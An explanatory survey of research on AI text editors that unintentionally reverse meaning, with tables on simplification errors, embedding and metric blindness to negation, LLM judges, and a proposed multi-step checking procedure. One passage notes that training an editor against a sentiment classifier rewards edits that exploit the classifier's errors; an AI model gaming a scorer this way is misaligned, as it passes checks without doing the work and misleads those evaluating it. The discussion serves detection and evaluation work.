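Text simplification also replaces words, usually with more common ones. A model that chooses replacements based on context can choose an antonym. Li's system was meant to make such swaps, as when it replaced "don't like" with "love", but in a simplifier they are mistakes.

Medical summaries contain mistakes of this kind. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examines summaries of reports on a stroke treatment that removes a clot from an artery. Four models made up facts at rates of 23% to 25%, and 45% of these errors were about which side of the body the vessel was on. "Left" and "right" fit the same sentences equally well. In another case, a summary called a successful treatment unsuccessful. The study gives this as an example but does not count such errors separately.

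#### A scale for simplification errors

Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, sorted errors into three types. An insertion adds information, a deletion removes it, and a substitution changes it. For each type, annotators gave every simplified sentence a severity label:

- **0:** no change, or a trivial one
- **1:** a real change that keeps the main idea
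- **2:** a change that loses the main idea
- **−1:** gibberish

Three people labelled each sentence, and the majority decided the label. The group applied the scheme to the output of five simplification systems and to the human-written simple sentences that such systems learn from. The table gives the results, in percent, for Wikilarge, a dataset that pairs sentences from Wikipedia with sentences from its Simple English edition.

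| Source of the simple sentence | Deletion, level 1 | Deletion, level 2 | Substitution, level 1 | Substitution, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 18.0 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Dress | 24.6 | 26.2 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| EditNTS | 24.2 | 20.8 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| T5 | 14.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Access | 34.9 | 5.7 | 18.6 | 8.2 |
| ControlTS | 39.1 | 11.3 | 15.1 | 1.7 |

Dress and EditNTS are recurrent networks, and the other three are transformers. Four of the five systems made severe substitutions more often than the dataset did, so Devaraj and colleagues concluded that the models introduce these errors. The models seem to learn deletions from the data. In Newsela, a second dataset of news stories that professionals rewrote for weaker readers, 42.9% of the simple sentences had lost the main idea of the original. Some of that information may have moved to a neighbouring sentence instead, because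 the editors rewrote whole articles, but a model trained on single pairs of sentences learns to drop it.

The percentages rise in steps of about 0.8 to 1 point, which suggests only 100 to 125 sentences per system. Annotators also agreed much less about substitutions than about deletions (0.20 versus 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

#### How many of these errors involve negation

The published figures don't show how many errors were reversals, because a lost "not" could be classed as a deletion, since a word is missing, or as a substitution, since the new sentence contradicts the old one. The severity levels don't identify reversals either. To train an automatic detector, the group made artificial errors by negating the auxiliary verbs in sentences, and labelled all of them level 1, which means the main idea is preserved. Most readers would put "The staff was friendly" at level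 2.

A medical source reported no difference in operating time or complication rates, but the simplified version reported that there wasn't enough evidence to determine whether an important difference existed. The negation moved from the difference to the evidence, so the simplified version no longer reports the finding. Devaraj's group lists this output as an insertion in one part of its paper and as a substitution in another, which shows how unstable the categories are.

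*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) presents a newer, finer taxonomy of 14 error types, but it also has no separate type for reversed meaning. Ten annotators applied it to sentences from scientific abstracts that large language models had simplified, and found at least one error in 69.16% of their 2,659 judgements. The type closest to an unwanted reversal is the "faithfulness hallucination", a statement that the source proves wrong, which appeared in 13.54% of judgements. In the invented example given with the definition, researchers who focus on self-driving vehicles become "not at all interested" in them.

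That 13.54% includes every kind of contradiction, such as a wrong number or a wrong name, so the share due to negation could be anywhere below it. The figure is also uncertain, because when five annotators judged the same 104 items, they agreed barely better than chance on the group of errors that includes contradictions (0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Some reversals would also escape this category, because an editor can mislead readers by deleting a negated clause without changing the polarity of the clause it keeps. In another of the taxonomy's examples, a study found that aspirin made heart attacks less likely in people over 50 but did nothing for younger people. The simplification keeps only the reduced risk. It doesn't contradict the source outright, but a younger reader would believe the opposite of what the study found. Vendeville and colleagues use the example for both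 overgeneralization and loss of content.

### Drifting towards the tone of the training data

Some editors reverse an opinion even though no negation is present. Ruiter, Kleinbauer and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Social Media Content for Self-Supervised Style Transfer*, built a system that rewrites toxic online comments in civil language. It should change the manner and keep the opinion. The group had no toxic comments paired with civil versions, so it used two separate collections, one of about 400,000 sentences that each contained a slur and one of about 137,000 sentences with no slurs. The system learns as follows:

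1. It converts the sentences of both collections into vectors and looks for a toxic and a neutral sentence that are each other's closest match.
2. It trains on each matched pair as if the neutral sentence were a translation of the toxic one.
3. For sentences without a match, it writes its own counterpart and trains on that as well.

The system sometimes does what its developers intended, as when it changed "what this jackass did" to "what he did". But it changed "Trump's a liar" to "Trump's a good man", which is also civil but means the opposite.

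Ruiter and colleagues examined the sample of 100 test sentences that they had also used for human ratings. The system reversed the writer's stance in 14% of them and produced an adequate rewrite in 39%. The group also reports that the developers of an earlier civility system had seen such reversals.

They blame the training data. The toxic collection is mostly negative in sentiment and the neutral one contains more positive sentences, so sorting comments by slurs also partly sorted them by opinion. A system trained to turn the first collection into the second is therefore rewarded for praise as well as politeness. The matching step may make this worse, since a compliment about a politician can closely match an insult about the same politician.

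The group did not test this explanation by balancing the sentiment of the two collections, but another of its experiments is consistent with it. Without the matching step, the system mostly copied its input, and the share of outputs classified as civil fell from 89.7% to 12.1%. The system therefore learns most of its edits from the matched pairs, and any bias in them would reach the output.

### Unwanted reversals in current models

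Today's language models can follow an instruction to leave the content alone, but they don't always do so. The figures in the 2026 studies described below cover all kinds of content, and none of the studies counts lost or added negations separately. The closest figure comes from translation, where the models Nguyen's group tested kept a sentence's polarity at least 93% of the time.

#### Revised essays

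In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each essay came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. The group gave the original essays and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for edits ranging from a general revision to fixing only the grammar.

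In one grammar-only edit, Claude Haiku reversed a student's argument. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America isn't ready. It left "do not outweigh" intact and swapped the two things being compared, so the reason now supports the opposite conclusion. A program that checked only whether the negation cue had survived would miss this error.

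The experts' comments dealt with claims and evidence as well as wording, so they could explain some changes of content. They are unlikely to explain the general pattern, since the models changed the emotional tone even more without them. The students' revisions moved their essays a little and in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in a shared direction, which Abdulhai and colleagues describe as towards support for self-driving cars. The study doesn't establish what causes this tendency, so its similarity to the drift in the civility system may be superficial.

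The evidence for a drift towards praise is mixed. The models' versions contained 37% to 54% more positive words than the original essays, but also 24% to 38% more negative ones. These figures come from matching single words against a dictionary, so "not safe" would add to the positive total if the dictionary lists "safe" as positive.

A second experiment found drift towards neutrality, which is a loss of stance rather than a reversal. A hundred people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a language model. Among those who had it write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without a model. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

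Explicit instructions don't rule out such changes. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) told Google's Gemma 4 31B to reword 80 short passages and keep every factual claim and qualification. Each passage already contained one planted change, such as "always" in place of "often", which the model had to copy exactly. A review of 24 of the rewrites flagged any possible further change of meaning, and found at least one in 20 of them. The planted changes concerned certainty, frequency and precision, not negation.

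#### Delegated documents

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured the damage 19 models did over long series of edits to documents from 52 fields, including recipes, accounts and computer code. Each test is an edit followed by its inverse. For example, a model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. A program written for each field compares the two versions and gives a score from 0 to 1.

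After ten such round trips, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all models was about 50%. Losses were greater in prose than in code and other highly structured text.

The group then divided the damage into two parts by counting elements, such as the steps of a recipe:

*coverage* = min(elements after / elements before, 1)

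*deletion* = 1 − *coverage*

*corruption* = *coverage* − *score*

If a recipe with ten steps comes back with nine and scores 0.7, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3 lost and corruption for the other 0.2. Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the damage in the weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The contrast was smaller in a separate analysis that sorted individual failures by type, where deletion made up 28% to 43% of failures in every model.

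These results suggest that the stronger models improved mainly by keeping whole elements. They don't show that better models drop fewer negations. If "Do not cover the pan" becomes "Cover the pan", the recipe still has the same number of steps, so the method records the missing words as corruption, and corruption hardly shrank. The two weaker models lost 85 to 90 points out of 100 over the whole series, and corruption accounted for 27% to 30% of that loss, or roughly 23 to 27 points. The two Claude models lost 27 to 34 points, and corruption accounted for 73% to 78% of that loss, or roughly 20 to 27 points. The comparison is rough because the shares come from only 38 of the 52 fields, and because a model that has already deleted most of a document has little left to corrupt.

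Laban and colleagues point out that deletion is easier to notice, since the document gets shorter, while corruption takes a careful reader to find. They also had to leave out open-ended requests, such as improving a text's style, because no second instruction can exactly undo such an edit, so their figures don't cover the kind of request that changed the argument in the student's essay.

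## How reversed meaning in edited text is detected

A careful reader can spot most reversals by comparing the edited text with its source, but nobody can check every sentence that a popular editor produces. Developers therefore use automatic scores, most of which measure how similar the edited text is to its source or to a version that a person wrote. Similarity is a poor guide to reversals because a sentence that has lost its "not" still closely resembles the original.

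### Word overlap

The simplest scores count shared words. One common form is

*F1* = 2 × (shared words) / (words in source + words in output),

which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an editor deletes "not" from a 20-word sentence and changes nothing else. All 19 words of the output also occur in the source, so the score is 38/39, or 0.97. A faithful paraphrase of 20 words that keeps half of the source's words scores 20/40, or 0.5. The reversed sentence comes out far ahead of the accurate one, and its score rises with length. Dropping "not" from the five words of "The staff was not friendly" gives 0.89, and dropping it from a 40-word sentence gives 0.99.

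BLEU, the overlap score that researchers use most often for style and sentiment transfer, counts matching runs of one to four words and penalizes short outputs. If an edit drops a "not" from the middle of a 20-word sentence, only six of the output's runs fail to match the source, and the BLEU score is still about 0.86. Paraphrases score much lower because they rarely share long runs of words with the source. *Style-transfer and Paraphrase* (2020) reports an average BLEU score of 0.01 for pairs of paraphrases and 0.00 for randomly paired sentences, so BLEU barely separates paraphrases from unrelated text.

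### Sentence vectors

A sentence-embedding model turns a whole sentence into one vector, and sentences with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *x* and *y*:

*similarity* = Σ *x*ₖ*y*ₖ / (|*x*| × |*y*|)

A similarity score of 1 means that the embedding vectors of two texts point the same way. A paraphrase can score well without sharing any words with the source, but a negation can score even higher. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. One model gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

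Cao then repeated the comparison on a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8 (roughly equivalent), the models placed the first sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner in 52% of cases. For near-paraphrases, rated 0.8 or higher, they still did so in about 23%.

Cao concludes that the models give topic and grammar priority over negation. That makes sense for a search engine, because someone who looks up whether polar bear DNA helps against obesity also wants pages where the answer is no. Long sentences probably weaken the effect of a negation further. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives one example, a 44-word sentence about university grants, in which added emphasis lowered the similarity more than negation did. Changing "may" to "may very well" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences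 gave 0.98.

### Metrics trained on negation

The first repair was to retrain the metrics. BLEURT is a metric built on BERT that learned to predict human quality ratings. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, show it giving a negated sentence a score of 0.67, which suggests a fairly good match. They built training data as follows:

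1. They collected pairs of sentences in which one negates or contradicts the other. Most came from a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims from Wikipedia with refutations, which often use an antonym instead of "not". Another 2,110 came from online reviews that a rule-based program had negated.
2. A paraphrasing model wrote a faithful rewording of each original sentence.
3. Negated pairs got the score 0 and paraphrases the score 1, which gave 68,780 pairs once the group had added each pair in reverse order.
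4. The group mixed in about 9,300 translations with human ratings, so that the models would not forget other kinds of error.

This produced NegBLEURT, a retrained version of a very small BLEURT, and NegMPNet, a retrained sentence-embedding model. The group tested both on DEMETR, a set of translations with planted errors. The table gives each metric's sensitivity, which is higher when the error lowers the score more. BLEURT-20 is a later standard version of BLEURT.

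| Planted error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | Embedding model before retraining | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Shuffled words | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

NegBLEURT is about six times as sensitive to negation as BLEURT-20, but its scores also vary more in general. A negation changes its score 57% as much as an unrelated sentence does, compared with 19% for BLEURT-20, so the gain is closer to threefold. NegBLEURT is also more sensitive to antonyms, which matters for simplifiers because they can reverse a sentence's meaning by swapping one word. This improvement depends heavily on the Wikipedia refutations. Without them, sensitivity to antonyms fell from 0.38 to 0.10 and sensitivity to negation from 0.93 to 0.35.

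NegBLEURT's score hardly changes when a sentence's words are shuffled, so it can't replace a check on grammar. NegMPNet's average score on 20 search tasks fell from 43.1 to 36.1, which fits the idea that search and negation require opposite properties in a vector. Anschütz and colleagues also acknowledge that their program negates only verbs and makes mistakes with sentences like "I have not yet been there".

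Cao avoids the loss on search by leaving the embedding model as it is and reweighting its output only for tasks where negation matters. The cosine is a sum with one term for each position in the vector, so it is possible to measure which positions respond to negation:

1. Collect sentences, each with a paraphrase and a negated version.
2. For each position *k*, calculate how much more it adds to the similarity with the paraphrase than to the similarity with the negation. Call the average over all sentences *v*ₖ.
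3. Rescale these averages so that the largest is 1, and give each position the weight

*w*ₖ = exp(*a* × *v*ₖ) / Σ exp(*a* × *v*ᵢ).

The constant *a* sets how strongly negation counts. Cao reports significant gains on both simple and complex tests of negation.

### Reversed reference translations

Translation metrics usually compare a system's output with a reference, which is a translation that a person wrote or corrected. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) deliberately damaged references in seven ways and left the outputs unchanged. One way was to have GPT-5.5 reverse the polarity of 705 reference passages in each of German, Chinese and Korean by adding or removing a negation and changing as little else as possible. In one German passage, adding one letter changed "eine Laufzeit" ("a runtime") to "keine Laufzeit" ("no runtime").

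The table shows how often the output scored higher against the reversed reference than against the original, which should never happen, and how far the score fell on average. For comparison, it also shows the fall when the group put typos into 30% of the reference and when they replaced the passage with a neighbouring one from the same document. Each metric has its own scale, so the falls are comparable only within a row.

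| Metric | Reversed reference scored higher | Fall, reversed polarity | Fall, typos | Fall, neighbouring passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (compares runs of characters) | 6% | 5.33 | 13.0 | 26.9 |
| BERTScore (compares word vectors) | 5% | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.066 |
| UniTE (trained metric) | 2% | 0.395 | 0.555 | 0.934 |
| xCOMET-XXL (trained metric) | 7% | 0.073 | 0.214 | 0.463 |
| MetricX-24-XXL (trained metric) | 4% | 1.16 | 6.19 | 7.11 |

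All five metrics usually moved in the right direction, but this test is easy to pass because almost any change to a reference makes it match the output less well. Even chrF, which does not measure meaning, failed in only 6% of cases.

For four of the metrics, reversing the meaning lowered the score at most a fifth as much as substituting a completely different passage did. UniTE reacted most strongly, at about two fifths. Typos, which Kim and colleagues think a good metric should ignore, lowered every score more than the reversal did, from 1.4 times as much for UniTE to 6 times as much for BERTScore. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the typos changed many more words. But a developer who rejects every output below some fixed score would probably throw out clumsy but accurate sentences before fluent ones with reversed meaning.

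Kim's group identifies replaced names, rather than negation, as the metrics' main weakness. Replaced names raised chrF's score in 98% of passages and xCOMET-XXL's in 27%. Reversed references had little effect on how the metrics ranked nine translation systems, with at most 2 of 36 pairs of systems changing places. A metric can therefore be good enough to compare systems but still miss a single sentence that a system reversed.

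### Scoring a requested reversal

When the user wants the sentiment to flip, developers usually report transfer accuracy, content preservation and fluency. Transfer accuracy is the share of outputs that a sentiment classifier assigns to the target sentiment. Developers often measure content preservation with BLEU or vector similarity between the output and the source, and they usually measure fluency with a language model's estimate of how probable the text is.

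Transfer accuracy is circular, because the classifier that scores the edits can also misread negation. Suppose a system has to turn "The staff was not friendly" into praise, and the classifier ignores negation. The classifier accepts "The staff was not wonderful", which is a failed reversal, and rejects "The staff was not rude", which is mild praise. In the evaluation of Delete-and-Retrieve, the classifier was also trained on the same reviews as the system it scored. A system and a classifier trained on the same texts are likely to make the same errors. Training an editor against a classifier, as Wu's group did, rewards edits that exploit the classifier's errors.

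*Style-transfer and Paraphrase* argues that treating sentiment transfer as a kind of style transfer leads to systematic errors in the content score, which measures similarity to the source. Sentiment is part of a sentence's meaning, so a successful flip must lower the similarity, and a system that copies its input gets the best possible content score.

#### Agreement with human ratings

Li and colleagues compared these scores with people's ratings of seven systems. On Yelp reviews, the correlation between transfer accuracy and human ratings of sentiment was 0.99, and both measures ranked the systems in the same order except for one tie. On Amazon reviews, the correlation was −0.04. Delete-and-Retrieve got the highest human rating for sentiment on Amazon, but the classifier assigned the target sentiment to only 48% of its outputs, compared with 74% for an older system that people rated lower.

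The group read the outputs and found that some kinds of product get mostly good or mostly bad reviews. The classifier had apparently learned to judge by the product, so it was unreliable on a negative review of something customers usually like. This shortcut differs from ignoring "not", but it distorts the score in the same way.

The Yelp figure is also weak evidence about negation. A correlation across seven systems shows that the classifier ranks them in roughly the right order, not that it judges any particular sentence correctly. Ranking them is easy when the classifier accepts 9% of one system's outputs and 95% of another's.

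Two studies from 2025 looked at single outputs. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of edits in English, Hindi and Bengali by GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and smaller models. The table gives the correlations for English sentiment transfer.

| Quality | Usual score | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Target sentiment | 0.51 (classifier) | 0.92 |
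| Content | 0.24 (BLEU), 0.54 (cosine) | 0.42 |
| Fluency | 0.13 (GPT-2 probability) | 0.43 |
| Overall | 0.32 (best existing scores combined) | 0.73 |

GPT-4 was far better than the classifier at judging sentiment but no better than cosine similarity at judging content. A small Llama 3.1 model did poorly throughout, with a correlation of 0.16 for sentiment, so not every language model is a reliable judge.

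Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, explain why similarity scores often look better than they should. On existing sentiment transfer data, BLEU and BERTScore correlated with human ratings of content at 0.50 and 0.53, compared with 0.36 for Llama 3 70B. They suspect that the good outputs in such data happen to stay close to the source while the bad ones stray from it. To test this, they wrote two rewrites of each source sentence. One changed the style strongly but kept the content, and the other stayed close to the original wording but contained an error.

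On the sentiment part of this new set, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was −0.82, meaning it tended to give higher scores to rewrites that people rated lower. Cosine similarity fell to −0.50 and BERTScore to −0.38, while Llama 3 70B, which was given the intended change of sentiment, reached 0.80. The set has only 50 sentiment examples, and its design almost guarantees that word-overlap metrics will fail. The planted errors were swapped, missing or invented facts, with no separate category for negation, but a lost "not" is similar because it barely changes the wording while reversing the meaning.

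### Entailment in both directions

Similarity scores measure how alike two sentences are, while an entailment model estimates whether one sentence must be true if the other is. Checking whether the source entails the output finds claims that the editor added or changed, and checking whether the output entails the source finds claims that the editor lost. The table shows the correct results for the source "The staff was not friendly and the room was cold".

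| Output | Does the source imply it? | Does it imply the source? | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room was cold and the staff unfriendly | Yes | Yes | None |
| The room was cold | Yes | No | Lost a complaint |
| The staff was rude and the room was cold | No | Yes | Made a complaint harsher |
| The staff was friendly and the room was cold | No | No | Reversed a complaint |

A check that runs only from source to output would pass the second version, even though it leaves out what the customer said about the staff. A stricter checker runs in both directions and uses the lower of the two probabilities as its score.

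The Mutual Implication Score works on this principle. *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing* (2023) reports that it correlated with human ratings of content preservation at 0.62 to 0.77 when informal text was rewritten as formal text, among the highest of many measures. Those ratings cover all kinds of lost content, so they don't show how well the score detects reversed meaning.

Sentiment transfer needs the opposite test because the edit is supposed to reverse the sentiment. If the input implies the output, as "The staff was not friendly" implies "The staff was not wonderful", the sentiment has not flipped.

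Checking entailment in both directions can miss a reversed meaning because entailment models misread negation too. A model that ignores "not" will answer that "The staff was not friendly" and "The staff was friendly" imply each other, so checking the second direction repeats the mistake and doesn't expose it. Cao describes an earlier experiment in which BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet still had trouble recognizing negation after extra training on negated pairs. RoBERTa-large's results on NMoNLI suggest that the check works only after training on examples where the negation matters.

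Newer models may be better suited to detecting reversed meaning. A sentence and its edited version usually describe the same event, and Qwen3-8B handled such pairs almost perfectly in Doan's experiments, though it did worse on natural text.

### Model judges and the rest of the passage

Developers increasingly ask a large language model whether an edit has kept the meaning. Kaliutau tested four such judges on the 80 passages with planted changes. In the first condition, the judge was given the original and a copy that differed only in the planted change. In the second, it was given the full rewrite, which kept the altered sentence word for word but reworded everything around it. The third used the same rewrites and added a short checklist to the instructions. Every version changed the meaning, so the judge should always have rejected it. The table gives the share of altered passages that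 each judge wrongly approved.

| Judge | Planted change only | Full rewrite | Full rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

Among passages with a verdict in both conditions, rewriting the surrounding text raised wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, and the checklist cut them by 24 to 76 points. No judge approved the planted change alone but rejected the same change inside a rewrite. Some verdicts were missing, but neither effect would reverse whatever those verdicts had been.

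One passage says that we "often" mistake familiarity for understanding, and the planted change replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek, acting as the judge, rejected the passage when this was the only change. It approved the rewrite containing the same change, which it noticed but called minor. With the checklist, it rejected the rewrite because of that change. Under the checklist, the judge must reject a passage that changes what the original claims, such as its negation, certainty, frequency, scope or cause, even when the gist survives.

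The audit provides less evidence about negation. Its planted changes were 40 of modality (such as "may" to "will"), 29 of frequency or quantity, and 11 of precision, and none removed a "not". Each prompt also included an explicit denial of the source as a control, which all four judges rejected every time. These judges therefore recognize an open contradiction, but a deliberately obvious denial is much easier to catch than a "not" dropped from the middle of a reworded paragraph. The audit doesn't show whether a judge would treat a small reversal as it treated "always" or find it too blatant to excuse.

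The checklist also needs to be tested for false alarms. The only acceptable texts the judges saw were originals with a heading added, and GLM still rejected 8 of these 77 when it used the checklist. Kaliutau didn't include faithful paraphrases, so some of the improvement may come from judges that simply became stricter. Many rewrites also changed the meaning in ways other than the planted one, which gave the judges other valid reasons to reject them.

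### A checking procedure

Each method catches an error that another misses, so a developer can combine them. Nobody has tested the following combination as a whole.

1. **Record the request.** Note for each edit whether the sentiment should stay or flip, because the later checks depend on it.
2. **Test the checkers.** Run the sentiment classifier and the entailment model on negation tests like those in CheckList, and replace any model that fails. This removes the circularity in which a misreading passes a bad edit.
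3. **Compare negation cues sentence by sentence.** List the cues on each side and flag every sentence that gained or lost one. This catches the dropped "not" that overlap scores miss. It also flags harmless edits such as "not friendly" to "unfriendly", and it misses "The staff was not rude", which still has its cue. Kim and colleagues used a similar count to estimate reversals in translations but did not rely on the result, because languages express negation differently.
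4. **Run entailment in both directions on each pair of sentences.** This catches opposites such as "friendly" and "rude", as well as lost or added claims. A negation-aware metric such as NegBLEURT gives a second opinion that doesn't depend on the entailment model. Working on single sentences keeps a long passage from diluting a small change.
5. **Run the sentiment classifier on source and output.** After a request to flip, this catches outputs that are still complaints, such as "The staff was not wonderful". After any other request, it catches drift in tone, such as the change from "Trump's a liar" to "Trump's a good man".
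6. **Ask a strong model judge, with a checklist.** Show it each original sentence next to its edited version, and add to the list the question of who or what each claim favours. This is aimed at errors that leave every cue in place, such as the essay in which Claude Haiku swapped the two sides of "do not outweigh".
7. **Plant errors to measure the misses.** Delete "not" from some known-good edits and mix them with faithful paraphrases. The share of planted reversals that gets through estimates how many real ones do, and the share of rejected paraphrases gives the rate of false alarms.
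8. **Have a person read the disagreements.** Show the reader both versions. A small random sample of the edits that passed every step will show whether all the checkers share a weakness.
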